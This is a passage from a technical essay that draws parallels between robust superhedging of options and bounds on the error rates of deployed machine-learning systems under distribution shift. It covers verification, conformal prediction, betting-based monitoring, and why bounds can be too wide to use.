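The true worst cases may be lower still. Attacks are useful for rejecting a system, since one distribution in the set with an unacceptable error rate is enough. They can also show how much a certificate could be improved. If an attack reaches an error of 30% and a certificate gives 35%, no other certificate can lower the bound by more than 5 points.

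### Estimates for small shifts

Another approach is to estimate how quickly the worst-case loss rises as the radius grows from zero. Bartl and colleagues derived the general formula. When the set limits the root mean square distance, it is

worst-case loss ≈ source loss + r × √(average squared steepness),

where the steepness at an input is the fastest rate at which the loss rises as the input moves. With a small budget, the most harmful plan moves each input in its steepest direction, and moves steeper inputs farther.

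For a call option, the martingale condition lowers the estimated increase per unit of radius from the stock price times √p to the stock price times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability that the call pays out. In the volatility example, the one-year call has a p of 48% and a price of 3.99 at 10% volatility. A radius of 0.01 in the distribution of returns adds about 0.50 to the price, or 0.69 without the condition. Raising the volatility by one percentage point adds only 0.40, because it allows no other change in the shape of the distribution.

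Bai and colleagues used the formula to estimate the worst-case accuracy of neural networks. When an attack makes a network misclassify an image, the loss on that image rises by roughly the difference between the typical losses on wrong and right answers. If this difference is 2 and the worst-case average loss is 0.4 higher than the source loss, the attack can have turned at most about 20% of images into errors. For a batch of 100 images and the largest type of network they tested, the estimates took 1.46 seconds to compute, compared with 2,369 seconds for a standard attack.

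As the radius r goes to zero, the formula's error shrinks faster than r, but the theorem doesn't bound the error at any particular radius. For example, an error of 1,000 × r² would satisfy the theorem, yet it would be 0.98 at a radius of 8/255. The estimate can be too low because it ignores curvature. For a loss of x² and a single data point at x = 1, the exact worst case is (1 + r)², but the formula gives 1 + 2r. At a radius of 0.1 the estimate is 1.2 instead of 1.21, and at a radius of 1 it is 3 instead of 4.

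Bai and colleagues blame this problem for their lower bounds at 8/255 that exceeded the accuracy under attack. They also tried replacing the formula with the loss found by a 50-step attack, which was more accurate but slower, and an attack can also underestimate the worst case. They warn that some users may apply the results to attacks that are too large.

### Upper bounds that hold at any radius

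Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, notes that the gradient formula is not a true upper bound and derives one that is. Let R(t) be the most that the loss can rise when any one test input moves by a distance of at most t. Then draw the lowest concave curve C that lies on or above R. If an input moves by t, its loss rises by at most C(t). Because C is concave, the average of these increases is at most the value of C at the average distance, so

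worst-case loss ≤ test loss + C(r).

The 11.6% certificate has the same geometry, with a straight line drawn above three points.

The usual alternative is the earlier Lipschitz bound, which is based on the loss's fastest rate of change. A curve can give a much lower bound. For example, the sigmoid function, a common component of neural networks, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If its input moves by 8, its output can change by at most 0.96, but the Lipschitz bound allows a change of 2.

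Finding R for a whole network is usually too hard, so Chu bounds each layer separately and combines the results. The largest change in one layer's output becomes the largest change in the next layer's input. The rules cover attention and layer normalisation, two components of modern language models. But for linear layers and many common activation functions, the curve is no lower than the Lipschitz line. If each of ten layers could double a change, the combined bound would be sound but probably too high to use, because it would allow the change to grow by a factor of 1,024 even if no input made every layer double it.

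Engineers often train classifiers on cross-entropy, a smooth loss that is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Le and colleagues prove that a classifier with no errors anywhere in the uncertainty set can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one that gets nearly everything wrong in the worst case. A certifier therefore can't rank classifiers by worst-case cross-entropy, but can still use it to bound the error rate, because the cross-entropy of a wrong answer is always at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the worst-case cross-entropy is at most 0.2, the error rate is at most 0.2/0.693, or about 29%.

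### Proofs for individual images

Another way to bound the error rate is to prove results about one image at a time. A neural network verifier takes an image and tries to prove that no change of up to a chosen size m can alter the network's answer. The Wasserstein dual can turn many such proofs into a bound for a whole uncertainty set. This combination is an inference from the dual. Set λ to 1/m. Then φ is 0 for every correctly classified image with a proof and at most 1 for every other image, so

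worst-case error ≤ share of images wrong or without a proof + r/m.

Suppose m is 0.1, the verifier succeeds for 90% of images, and the radius is 0.002. The bound is then 10% + 0.002/0.1 = 12%. With 10,000 independent test images, allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence adds about half a percentage point. The certifier has to fix m before seeing the test images. A bound based on the most sensitive test input, by contrast, can become vacuous if a single correctly classified image lies very close to a misclassified one.

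Many verifiers work on ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs the larger of its input and zero. Fixing which units output zero makes the network linear, so a verifier can split the problem into cases and check each one for a contradiction between its linear constraints. For example, x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2 add up to 0 ≤ −1, so no x satisfies both. The multipliers applied to the constraints before adding them, here both 1, are called a Farkas certificate. If requiring the answer to change leads to a contradiction in every case, the network's answer cannot change.

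Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) therefore has the solver export its multipliers as fractions, which a small, separate program checks with exact arithmetic. A user then has to trust the checker but not the solver.

These proofs can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that they take a lot of memory to store, and that verifiers have to turn off some of their faster methods to produce them. It proposes proving the property for a simplified network, then proving that the simplification covers everything the original network can do. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead removes steps that the final proof doesn't need, which adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

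Researchers compare neural network verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). But *BlockCert* (2025) describes the guarantees from existing tools as applying to moderately sized networks. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, it instead replaces each block with an explicit approximation and attaches a certificate of how closely the two match on a given set of data. Anyone can recheck the certificate, but a close match on that data does not by itself bound the error on new inputs.

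## Guarantees that depend on acting after deployment

The bounds so far apply to a system that runs unchanged whatever happens. An option seller can do better because a superhedge specifies how many shares to hold after each price move.

Suppose the stock at 100 can move by up to 20% in each of two periods, and the seller owes a call with a strike of 100 at the end. The final price can be anywhere from 64 to 144. A seller who trades only at the start needs 19.8 to be sure of covering the call, and holds 0.55 of a share. A seller who can trade again after the first move starts with the same holding but needs only 11:

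| Stock after the first move | Value of the hedge | Amount needed from then on | Shares to hold next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 11 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 22 | 22 | 0.92 |

After a fall to 80, the seller can sell all the shares because the stock can't get back above 96. After a rise to 120, the seller buys more shares. If the stock stays at 100, the seller has 1 to spare.

By the same reasoning, a certifier may be able to justify a lower bound by counting on what the deployer will do when something changes. The certificate then covers the system together with the deployer's response rule, and no longer applies if the deployer ignores that rule.

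### What a deployer can do instead of trading

Unlike the seller's trades, a deployer's responses mostly come after the first losses and can only prevent further ones.

| Response | What it costs | Losses it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Labels for a sample of answers, and time spent on false alarms | All errors before the alarm |
| Abstaining on doubtful inputs | Unanswered requests | Errors on inputs that the system wrongly trusts |
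| Handing inputs to a fallback | Staff or a second system on standby, and slower answers | The fallback's own errors |
| Recalibrating | New labelled data, and often fewer answers | Errors made while the deployer collects the data |
| Withdrawing the system | The whole service | Past errors whose effects continue, such as files that an agent has deleted |

Priye and colleagues tested several of these responses on a system that sorts requests by intent and answers only when it seems reliable. They wanted at least 90% of its answers to be correct. In one test, they raised the share of requests that fit none of the system's categories from 6.25% in the original data to 30%. This is a label-prior shift, in which the proportions of the correct answers change but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. With no response to the shift, only 75.3% of the system's answers were correct.

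They also created conditional shifts by turning some of the system's confident correct answers into errors.

| Shift | Response | Answers that were correct | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no category | Reweighting with the exact proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests fit no category | Reweighting with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional shift | Recalibrating on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
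| 10% conditional shift | Recalibrating on new labels | No certificate | 0% |

Reweighting makes the calibration data resemble the new mix of requests. Using the exact proportions restored the guarantee, but more than half of the requests then needed a fallback. With estimated proportions, the system answered more requests but missed the 90% target. The exact version also drops examples until the mix is right. Raising one type of request from 6.25% to 30% of the data this way leaves only about a fifth of the examples.

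Reweighting cannot correct for the conditional shifts, because the inputs have not changed. New labels corrected for the smaller shift, but the system again lost about half its answers. Under the larger shift, it stopped answering altogether. This keeps the error rate at zero, so a useful guarantee also needs a minimum answer rate.

Monitoring was slow. The monitor labelled 5% of requests and checked two signals at 40 points in time. Its detection rate for a 2.5% conditional shift was only 11.3% within 2,000 probes. If each probe is one labelled request, 2,000 probes cover 40,000 requests, and the shift could cause up to 1,000 extra wrong answers over that span.

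### Recomputing the price as information arrives

To count on a response, the certifier has to work out what the deployer should do after each possible event. *The robust superreplication problem* (Carassus, Obłój and Wiesel, 2019) does this for option sellers by working backward from the final date. On that date, the seller needs exactly the payout. One period earlier, the seller needs the smallest amount that, with a single trade, covers the next date's requirement in every case the set allows. Repeating this step back to the present gives today's price.

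In the two-period example, the seller will need 0 if the stock falls to 80 and 22 if it rises to 120. At prices in between, the amount needed lies below the straight line between these two points. The seller can match this line with a single holding of shares, so today's price is the line's height at 100, which is 11. In general, to find today's price, we take the lowest concave curve on or above the amounts needed tomorrow and read its height at the current stock price. Chu's certificates for neural networks use a similar curve.

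Carassus and colleagues prove that there is a hedge whose value equals the recomputed price on every date, once the seller has taken out any surplus. The seller can therefore recompute the price after each move without ever having to add cash.

A claim may have several cheapest hedges. In one of their examples, a stock costs 2 and could later have any nonnegative price, and the claim pays the stock's lowest price over two periods. The claim costs 2 to superhedge, and the seller can hold anything from zero to one share in the first period. To choose between such hedges, they suggest using a subset of the models that reflects the seller's own views. A deployer could do the same, using the full set to rule out responses that break the guarantee and a realistic forecast to choose among the rest.

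### Worst cases that combine freely

The backward calculation picks the worst distribution for the next period separately after each possible history, so the uncertainty set has to contain every combination of these choices. Carassus and colleagues ensure this by listing the possible distributions for the next period after each history and including every way of joining them together. *Robust Superhedging with Jumps and Diffusion* (Nutz, 2014) proves a superhedging theorem for continuous trading when prices can jump. It also assumes that the set satisfies conditions for dynamic programming, the general name for such backward calculations.

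Suppose a company staffs its human fallback for the kind of day it had yesterday, quiet or busy, and loses 1 if today is different. Each day is busy with the same probability, independently of the others. That probability is either 20% or 80%, and nobody knows which. In both cases, the chance that today differs from yesterday, causing a loss, is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

The backward calculation gives 80% because it assumes that 20% of days are busy after a busy day and 80% after a quiet one. No distribution in the set follows this pattern, so the bound is true but higher than necessary. But the 32% bound will be hard for the company to maintain. Whether the first day is quiet or busy, rates of 20% and 80% both remain possible afterward, and the worst-case chance of a loss is then 80%. A company that set aside money for the 32% bound would be short the next day, even though nothing surprising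 had happened.

Operations researchers use the same condition for Markov decision processes, which model a series of decisions. In each state, the chosen action determines a cost and the probabilities of the next state. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published methods for the case in which these probabilities are uncertain. They assumed rectangularity, which means that the worst-case probabilities for one state and action do not restrict those for any other. The lowest worst-case cost from time t onward is then

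V_t(s) = min over a of max over p in U(s, a) of [cost(s, a) + E_p[V_{t+1}]],

where s is the state, a is the action and U(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities for the next state. For a deployed system, the state could record recent monitoring results, and the actions could be to continue, label more answers, use the fallback or withdraw. Treating rectangularity as the counterpart of the condition in superhedging is an inference, but both let worst cases in different periods combine freely.

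This freedom can make a bound much higher. In an earlier example, group C made up 26% of inputs in one month and 2% in the other eleven, and the yearly error rate was 5.4%. If the evidence rules out a second bad month but the calculation still lets every month be bad regardless of the others, the bound rises to 15.9%. The certifier can bring it back to 5.4% by adding to the state whether the bad month has already happened. But this works only for things the deployer can observe. The company with the fallback cannot add the true share of busy days to the state, because nobody knows it.

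Limits that apply to the whole period cause a similar problem. Carassus and colleagues leave out options that the seller can buy only at the start, because the backward calculation typically fails when they are included. A certifier who knows the yearly average of a deployment statistic but has no limits for individual months should expect the same difficulty.

### Option prices from low-regret trading

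The seller can also hedge without assigning any probabilities. In online learning, an algorithm makes a decision, sees the result and then makes the next one. Its regret is how much worse it does than a benchmark, such as the best fixed decision in hindsight. *Online Trading Algorithms and Robust Option Pricing* (DeMarzo and Kremer) uses online trading algorithms to derive upper and lower bounds on option prices.

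Suppose a trading algorithm starts with 100 and always ends within 12 of the better of keeping the cash and buying one share. If it starts with 112, it ends with at least 100 or the final stock price, whichever is higher. This is enough to repay 100 and cover a call with a strike of 100, so the superhedging price of the call is at most 12.

An algorithm with less regret therefore gives a tighter upper bound on the option's price. The bounds in *Robust option pricing*, by DeMarzo, Kremer and Mansour, depend only on the stock's realised quadratic variation, which is essentially the sum of its squared price changes. They hold even if the stock price jumps.

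*Minimax Option Pricing Meets Black-Scholes in the Limit* (Abernethy, Frongillo and Wibisono, 2012) treats hedging as a game between an investor and an adversary who chooses the price moves, with a limit on the variance of each move. As trading becomes more frequent, the lowest price that protects the investor approaches the Black–Scholes price for any claim whose payout is convex and changes at a limited rate. The adversary's best strategy approaches the random process that Black and Scholes assumed, so their model is the worst case for this uncertainty set.

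That result does not provide a hedging rule, and it rules out large jumps. Abernethy, Bartlett and colleagues, in *How to Hedge an Option Against an Adversary*, address both problems. Their adversary has a budget c for the sum of the squared returns and can make no single return larger than ζ. With m rounds left, the investor's worst-case loss is

V_m(S, c) = min over Δ of max over r of [V_{m−1}((1 + r)S, c − r²) − Δr],

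where S is the stock price, Δ is the amount invested and r is the next return. A large move today leaves less of the budget for later, which links the periods. The backward calculation still works because the remaining budget is part of the state. A nearly optimal rule is to invest what Black and Scholes would, with the remaining budget in place of the remaining time. Mykland's hedge also uses up a budget of price variation in this way.

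For the one-year call from earlier, a budget of 0.09 corresponds to a volatility of 30%. As the largest permitted jump shrinks to zero, the price approaches 11.92. But the error bound for a fixed jump size is

(18c + 8/√(2π)) × 100 × ζ^(1/4),

which is 152 when jumps can be as large as 1%. The stock itself costs only 100 and would cover the call, so the bound is vacuous at that jump size, although the true error may be much smaller.

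A certifier could similarly limit the total shift over a deployment and lower the bound as the system uses up the limit. This is an inference. The method would require measuring the shift as it happens, which is difficult for a conditional shift.

### Coverage over a long sequence

Prediction sets can have a guarantee of this kind too. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the size of the sets after every answer. Let α be the target miss rate and a_t the miss rate that the method aims for on input t. The update is

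a_{t+1} = a_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the prediction set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. If α is 10% and γ is 0.01, a miss lowers a_t by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it by 0.001.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T inputs:

a_{T+1} − a_1 = γ × (αT − number of misses).

If a_t falls to 0 or below, the prediction set contains every possible answer and can't miss. If it reaches 1 or more, the set is empty and always misses. The value of a_t therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the overall miss rate differs from α by at most

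(max(a_1, 1 − a_1) + γ) / (γT).

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. With a_1 = 0.1, the miss rate is at most 19.1% over the first 1,000 inputs and at most 10.9% over the first 10,000.

But the guarantee does not limit when the misses occur. Suppose a hospital's first 900 images are so easy that no set misses. Over those images, a_t rises from 0.1 to 1 and the sets shrink. If the hospital then installs a new camera and the next 100 sets all miss, a_t falls back to 0.1. The miss rate over the 1,000 images is the guaranteed 10%, but every patient examined with the new camera got a wrong set. The easy period made these misses more likely by shrinking the sets.

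A larger γ shortens such runs. With γ at 0.05, three misses in a row bring a_t from 0.1 to below zero, after which the next set contains every answer. However, a larger γ also makes the sets vary a lot in size even when nothing has changed. A method could reach 90% coverage by giving every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time, so a certifier should check the size of the sets as well as the miss rate.

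### Monitoring as a series of bets

A deployer can leave the system alone until there is good evidence that the guarantee has failed, instead of adjusting it continuously. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely, so the monitor that Priye and colleagues used divides the permitted chance of a false alarm among its checks. With betting-based monitoring, the deployer can check after every label without dividing that chance.

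An imaginary gambler starts with 1 and bets against the claim that the expected loss is at most α. After each labelled answer with loss ℓ_t, the gambler's wealth becomes

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(ℓ_t − α)).

The gambler chooses λ_t, between 0 and 1/α, before seeing the label. If the claim is true, the bets lose money or break even on average, so by Ville's inequality (1939) the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A deployer who sounds the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

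This is a superhedging argument. With δ in starting cash, the gambler never goes into debt and has at least 1 whenever the alarm sounds. The strategy therefore superhedges a claim that pays 1 if there is a false alarm, and its cost, δ, is an upper bound on the probability of a false alarm.

The inequality does not show how quickly the monitor will catch a real problem. Suppose a certificate guarantees an error rate of at most 5%, and the deployer labels a random 5% of answers. The next table gives roughly how long the gambler needs to reach 20 with the best constant bet for each true error rate.

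| True error rate | Labels needed | Answers given by then | Errors beyond the promised 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | 2,900 | 145 |
| 7.5% | 520 | 10,400 | 260 |
| 6% | 3,020 | 60,400 | 604 |

The smallest shift does the most damage before the alarm because it takes the longest to detect. In practice the gambler does not know the true error rate and has to learn how much to bet, so detection usually takes longer. Labelling twice as many answers halves the damage but doubles the labelling cost per answer.

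### When the correct answers arrive late

Adaptive conformal inference and betting-based monitoring both need correct answers, which may come late. A lender, for example, may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays.

In *Superhedging duality for multi-action options under model uncertainty with information delay*, Aksamit, Guo and colleagues (2021) study the related problem of pricing financial contracts that let the buyer make choices along the way, such as how much gas to take each week. The seller learns about each choice up to l periods after the buyer makes it. They prove that the superhedging price is the same as if the seller learned of each choice immediately but the buyer could see l periods into the future.

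The stock with three possible prices shows why. Suppose the buyer must choose today between a call and a put, both with a strike of 100. Either one costs 10 to superhedge, so a seller who hears the choice immediately needs 10. If the seller hears it only after the stock has moved, the hedge must cover the call at 120 and the put at 80. With x in cash and h shares bought at 100, this requires x + 20h ≥ 20 and x − 20h ≥ 20, so the seller needs 20. The seller would also need 20 if the buyer could choose after seeing the price, because the buyer would then pick whichever option pays.

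In this theorem, the seller sees stock prices on time and learns only the buyer's choices late. Applying it to late labels is therefore an inference, in which the shift corresponds to the buyer's hidden choice and the labels reveal it. A cautious certifier would then calculate the bound as if an adversary could choose today's shift after seeing everything that happens before the labels arrive, including the inputs that arrive in that time.

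The certifier must also count the losses during the delay. Suppose the three-group classifier handles 1,000 inputs a day and labels take 30 days. If the mix of groups changes so that the error rate rises from 4.4% to 17%, the system makes about 3,780 extra errors before the first label from the new mix arrives. Recalibrating or withdrawing the system cannot reverse those errors. If the deployer can detect the change from unlabelled inputs, it can respond earlier, but a conditional shift may stay hidden for the full 30 days.

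Aksamit and colleagues also show that a delay of up to l periods is as expensive as a delay of exactly l periods, because in the worst case all the information arrives as late as possible. By the same reasoning, a deployer who receives most labels within a week and the rest within 30 days has to use the 30-day bound, unless there is evidence that the early labels are representative of the late ones. They may not be, since a lender sees a missed first payment long before a default in the last month.

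## When the bound is too wide to use

A correct bound can still be useless. The holder of a call can never gain more than the stock is worth, so anyone who sells a call can cover it by owning one share. The seller therefore learns nothing from a superhedging price equal to the stock price, just as a certifier learns nothing from a bound of 100% on an error rate.

Less extreme bounds may also be too wide, depending on the decision. A list of seven possible diagnoses might help a doctor, but seven possible labels do not help a sorting machine that has to act on one.

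### From 10 to the price of the stock

In the three-price example, the stock costs 100 and can end at 80, 100 or 120, and a call with a strike of 100 costs 10 to superhedge. If the lowest possible price is L and the highest is H, the cost is

(H − 100) × (100 − L) / (H − L).

The next table widens the range step by step.

| Lowest price | Highest price | Superhedging price | Shares in the hedge | Chance of the highest price in the worst case |
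|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 10 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 60 | 140 | 20 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0 | 200 | 50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 90 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 99 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0 | No limit | 100 | 1 | Approaches 0 |

In the row with a highest price of 10,000, the worst martingale measure makes the stock worthless 99% of the time. The expected final price is still 100, because the stock reaches 10,000 in the remaining 1% of cases. The call pays 9,900 in those cases, so its expected payout is 99.

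A limit on either side would prevent this. If the stock cannot fall below 80, the call costs at most 20, however high the stock can go. If it cannot rise above 120, the call costs at most 16.67, even if the stock can become worthless.

A put with a strike of 100 is a closer parallel to an error rate because its payout has a maximum of 100, which it pays if the stock becomes worthless. As the upper limit on the stock price disappears, the cost of superhedging the put also rises to 100. The seller must then hold the largest possible payout in cash, just as a certifier with a vacuous bound must assume that every answer is wrong.

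### Ordinary models with the widest possible range

Such extreme distributions may look artificial, but common models of stock prices allow them. Eberlein and Jacod (1997), in *On the range of options prices*, studied models in which the price moves only by jumps. Real markets quote one price for buyers and another for sellers, and it would have been satisfactory, they write, if the different pricing measures had produced a range of about that size. Instead, they proved that in many jump models the possible values of a call fill the whole interval from

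(stock price − discounted strike)⁺ to the stock price,

where ⁺ means that a negative number counts as zero. For a stock at 100, a strike of 80 and an interest rate of zero, the call could be worth anything between 20 and 100. Any price outside this interval would allow arbitrage under every model, so the jump model adds no information.

The theorem requires that downward jumps of any size be possible, and that small jumps in each direction be frequent enough for their sizes to add up to infinity. One model that meets these conditions uses the hyperbolic distribution, which Eberlein had earlier found to fit stock returns well.

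The proof shows where the width comes from. Since a pricing measure can change how often possible events happen, it can make crashes common. Suppose that the stock loses almost all its value with probability c and otherwise ends at 100/(1 − c), which keeps its expected price at 100. A call with a strike of 100 is then worth

(1 − c) × (100/(1 − c) − 100) = 100c.

If c is 1%, the call is worth 1, and if c is 99%, it is worth 99.

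Jumps are not necessary for this result. Frey and Sin (1999), in *Bounds on European Option Prices under Stochastic Volatility*, considered models in which the price moves continuously but its volatility varies at random, with no upper limit. They found that the call's value again ranges over the whole interval. The Black–Scholes price of the one-year call used earlier shows why:

| Constant volatility | Price of the call |
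|---|---|
| 30% | 11.92 |
| 100% | 38.3 |
| 200% | 68.3 |
| 400% | 95.4 |

Because the model allows any level of volatility, some pricing measures make extremely high volatility almost certain. The stock then ends close to zero in nearly every case and at an enormous price in a few, as in the last rows of the earlier table, so the cheapest superhedge is to buy and hold the stock. Other pricing measures make volatility almost disappear, and under them the call is worth almost nothing.

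Frey and Sin conclude that the seller of an option in such a model has to bear some of the volatility risk. The bound becomes useful again if volatility has an upper limit. For a wide class of models, the cheapest superhedge is then the Black–Scholes hedge at that limit, which costs 11.92 if the limit is 30%.

Cvitanić, Pham and Touzi independently reached a similar result in *Super-replication in stochastic volatility models under portfolio constraints* (1999) and extended it to other payouts. The superhedging price is the height, at today's stock price, of the lowest concave curve on or above the payout. For a call, this curve is a straight line whose height equals the stock price.

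### When knowing the model does not help

Learning more about how the stock behaves may not help a seller with a wide bound. Dolinsky and Neufeld (2016) proved in *Super-replication in Fully Incomplete Markets* that even perfect knowledge of the model may not lower the price.

A market is fully incomplete if its pricing measures can imitate almost any pattern of volatility. The exact condition covers every volatility process that depends only on the random shocks to the stock price, varies continuously, starts at today's level and stays between two positive limits. For each such process, some pricing measure must keep the model's own volatility close to it with high probability. In such a market, a seller who knows the model exactly needs as much cash as one who has to cover the claim on every continuous price path. This theorem applies to bounded payouts that change gradually with the path,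 even if the seller can also buy a finite number of options at the start.

Several standard models are fully incomplete. They include the Heston, Hull–White and Scott models, in which volatility has its own source of randomness, and newer models in which volatility follows a much rougher path.

The same should be true of a learned system if the certifier's method keeps only the list of possible inputs, although this is an inference from the theorem. In the three-group example, such a method gave a bound of 50%, and no evidence about how often inputs from C occur would have lowered it.

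Even in a fully incomplete market, a single well-chosen instrument can make a large difference. Neufeld (2017), in *Buy-and-Hold Property for Fully Incomplete Markets when Super-replicating Markovian Claims*, shows that buying and holding the stock is the cheapest superhedge for any nonnegative payout that depends only on the final price and meets a mild continuity condition. He then shows that this can fail as soon as the seller of a call can also trade a put with the same strike. Whatever the final stock price,

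call payout = put payout + stock price − 100.

If the put costs 8, the seller can buy it, borrow 100 and buy one share. This reproduces the call exactly, so the superhedging price falls from 100 to 8, even though the seller has learned nothing about future volatility.

### Instruments that miss the payout

For other instruments, such as forward-start options, most of the uncertainty remains. A forward-start option has a strike that depends on the stock price at a later date. If the strike equals the stock price one year from now and the option expires six months after that, the payout depends on how much the stock rises between the two dates. We can infer the distribution of the price on each date from the prices of ordinary options, but not how the two prices are related.

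Suppose option prices imply that the stock will be at 90 or 110 on the first date, with equal probability. On the second date, it will be at 70, 90, 110 or 130, with probabilities of 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. Two martingale measures that match all these figures give very different price changes between the dates:

| Change between the dates | Few large moves | Many moderate moves |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of 40 | 5% | 0% |
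| Fall of 20 | 10% | 30% |
| No change | 70% | 40% |
| Rise of 20 | 10% | 30% |
| Rise of 40 | 5% | 0% |
| Expected payout of the forward-start option | 4 | 6 |

Every martingale measure that agrees with the option prices gives a value between 4 and 6. A seller who wants to be certain of covering the option therefore needs 6, which is 50% more than its lowest possible value.

Beiglböck and colleagues calculated ranges of this kind from real prices of options on the DAX, the main German stock index, as of 2 February 2012. The options expired after one year and after eighteen months, with 18 strikes from 30% to 200% of the index level. From these prices they bounded the prices of forward-start options whose strikes were between 0.5 and 1.5 times the later index level. They concluded that ordinary option prices constrain forward-start prices poorly, and they criticised the practice of fitting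 a stochastic volatility model to ordinary options and then relying on it to price contracts that depend strongly on future volatility. Two models that matched the ordinary options gave forward-start prices inside the bounds, so a good fit to ordinary options does not determine the forward-start price.

The same method gave tighter bounds for Asian options, whose payout depends on the stock's average price. How useful ordinary options are as hedging instruments therefore depends on the contract.

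*No-arbitrage bounds for the forward smile given marginals* (2016) treats the same problem for forward-start straddles, which pay the size of the move in either direction, and proposes a discretisation scheme to simplify the calculation. Real quotes widen the range further because buyers and sellers face different prices. *Bid–Ask Martingale Optimal Transport* (2026) compares bounds that account for this difference with bounds that use the average of the two quotes. Although the quotes differ by only one percentage point of volatility, the range for forward-start options is wider than the one computed from the averages.

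A certifier can run into the same problem. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" to 10% of deployment inputs, and official statistics show that "yes" is correct for 10% of them. The classifier might be right every time, or it might be wrong whenever it answers "yes" and miss every true "yes". The error rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20%, even though the certifier knows both frequencies exactly. Only data that pair the classifier's answers with the correct ones can narrow this range.

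### How large prediction sets become

Long and colleagues measured the drawbacks of robustness on images, exam questions and vehicle movements. In the classification experiments, they scored each possible answer as 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to it. They used 1,000 calibration examples to set the threshold for the prediction sets, aiming for at least 90% coverage in at least 90% of calibration samples.

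The image experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and a standard classifier called ResNet-152. Calibration used clean photographs, and testing used ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions at five levels of severity. With no allowance for the shift, coverage under Gaussian noise fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the most severe.

The next thresholds tested were based on a Lévy–Prokhorov set, in which every score can move by up to 0.002 and 2% of scores can change by any amount. The results below are for the mildest level of motion blur, over 200 calibration samples.

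| Method | Average coverage | Samples with at least 90% coverage | Median set size | Samples in which every set contains all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for shift | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Shift allowance, average promise | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Shift allowance, higher-ranked score | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Shift allowance, 0.02 added to the score | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

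The last two methods add protection against an unlucky calibration sample. One sets the threshold at about the 955th smallest of the 1,000 scores plus 0.002, and the other sets it at the 920th smallest plus 0.022. Scores cannot exceed 1, so if the 920th score is above 0.978, the second method's threshold exceeds 1 and the set includes every label. This happened in 34% of the samples.

A guaranteed margin would have to be larger than 0.02. For N calibration examples and an accepted chance β of a bad sample, Long and colleagues give it as

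(1/m) × √(ln(2/β) / (2N)),

where m is a lower limit on the density of the scores. If the scores spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, m can be at most 1. The margin is then at least 0.039 for 1,000 examples and a β of 10%. Long and colleagues used 0.02 because it was the smaller of the two margins they tried on unshifted images, and it had just met the target there. A margin of 0.039 would produce sets with all 1,000 labels even more often.

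They also chose the shift allowance knowing what the shift would be, so that the method with the average guarantee would reach 90% coverage at the mildest severity. A certifier who has to choose the allowance before deployment may need a larger one, which would produce larger prediction sets. When they kept the allowance fixed and made the corruption worse, every method lost coverage. The method with the higher-ranked score met its target at the two mildest levels for noise, blur and fog. At the most severe level, the method with the added margin still reached 90% coverage in roughly 40% of samples, but it did so by including every label.

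Prediction sets for exam questions are even more sensitive to an added margin. Long and colleagues tested the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU, a collection of four-option questions, with no shift between calibration and testing. The model answered 71.7% of the questions correctly. Many scores were close to 1, so a margin of only 0.003 made every set contain all four options in 16% of samples. A margin of 0.002 did so in 1.9% of samples. The methods that used a higher-ranked score averaged about two options per set, and they never produced a sample in which every set contained all four.

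The vehicle experiment used nuScenes, a collection of recorded traffic. A simple predictor assumed that each vehicle would keep its speed and direction for six seconds, and the prediction set was a circle around the predicted position. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference. Long and colleagues then calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on vehicles that were turning:

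| Method | Coverage of turning vehicles | Samples with at least 90% coverage | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for shift | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| Shift allowance, average promise | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
| Shift allowance, margin added to the distance | 94.1% | 99.9% | 33.1 m |
| Shift allowance, higher-ranked distance | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |

Distance has no maximum, so the circle grows smoothly and never becomes strictly vacuous. But a radius of 36.7 metres makes it 73 metres across, which may leave a self-driving car nowhere to go.

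Most of that width comes from the predictor's inability to anticipate a turn, not from the robust method. For turning vehicles, 10% of the prediction errors are larger than 29.7 metres, so even a certifier who knew the error distribution exactly would need a circle of that radius for 90% coverage. Allowing for an uncertain shift and a limited sample adds at most another 7 metres.

### Finding the cause of a wide bound

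These results suggest tests that a certifier can run before trying to lower a bound. The tests themselves are inferences.

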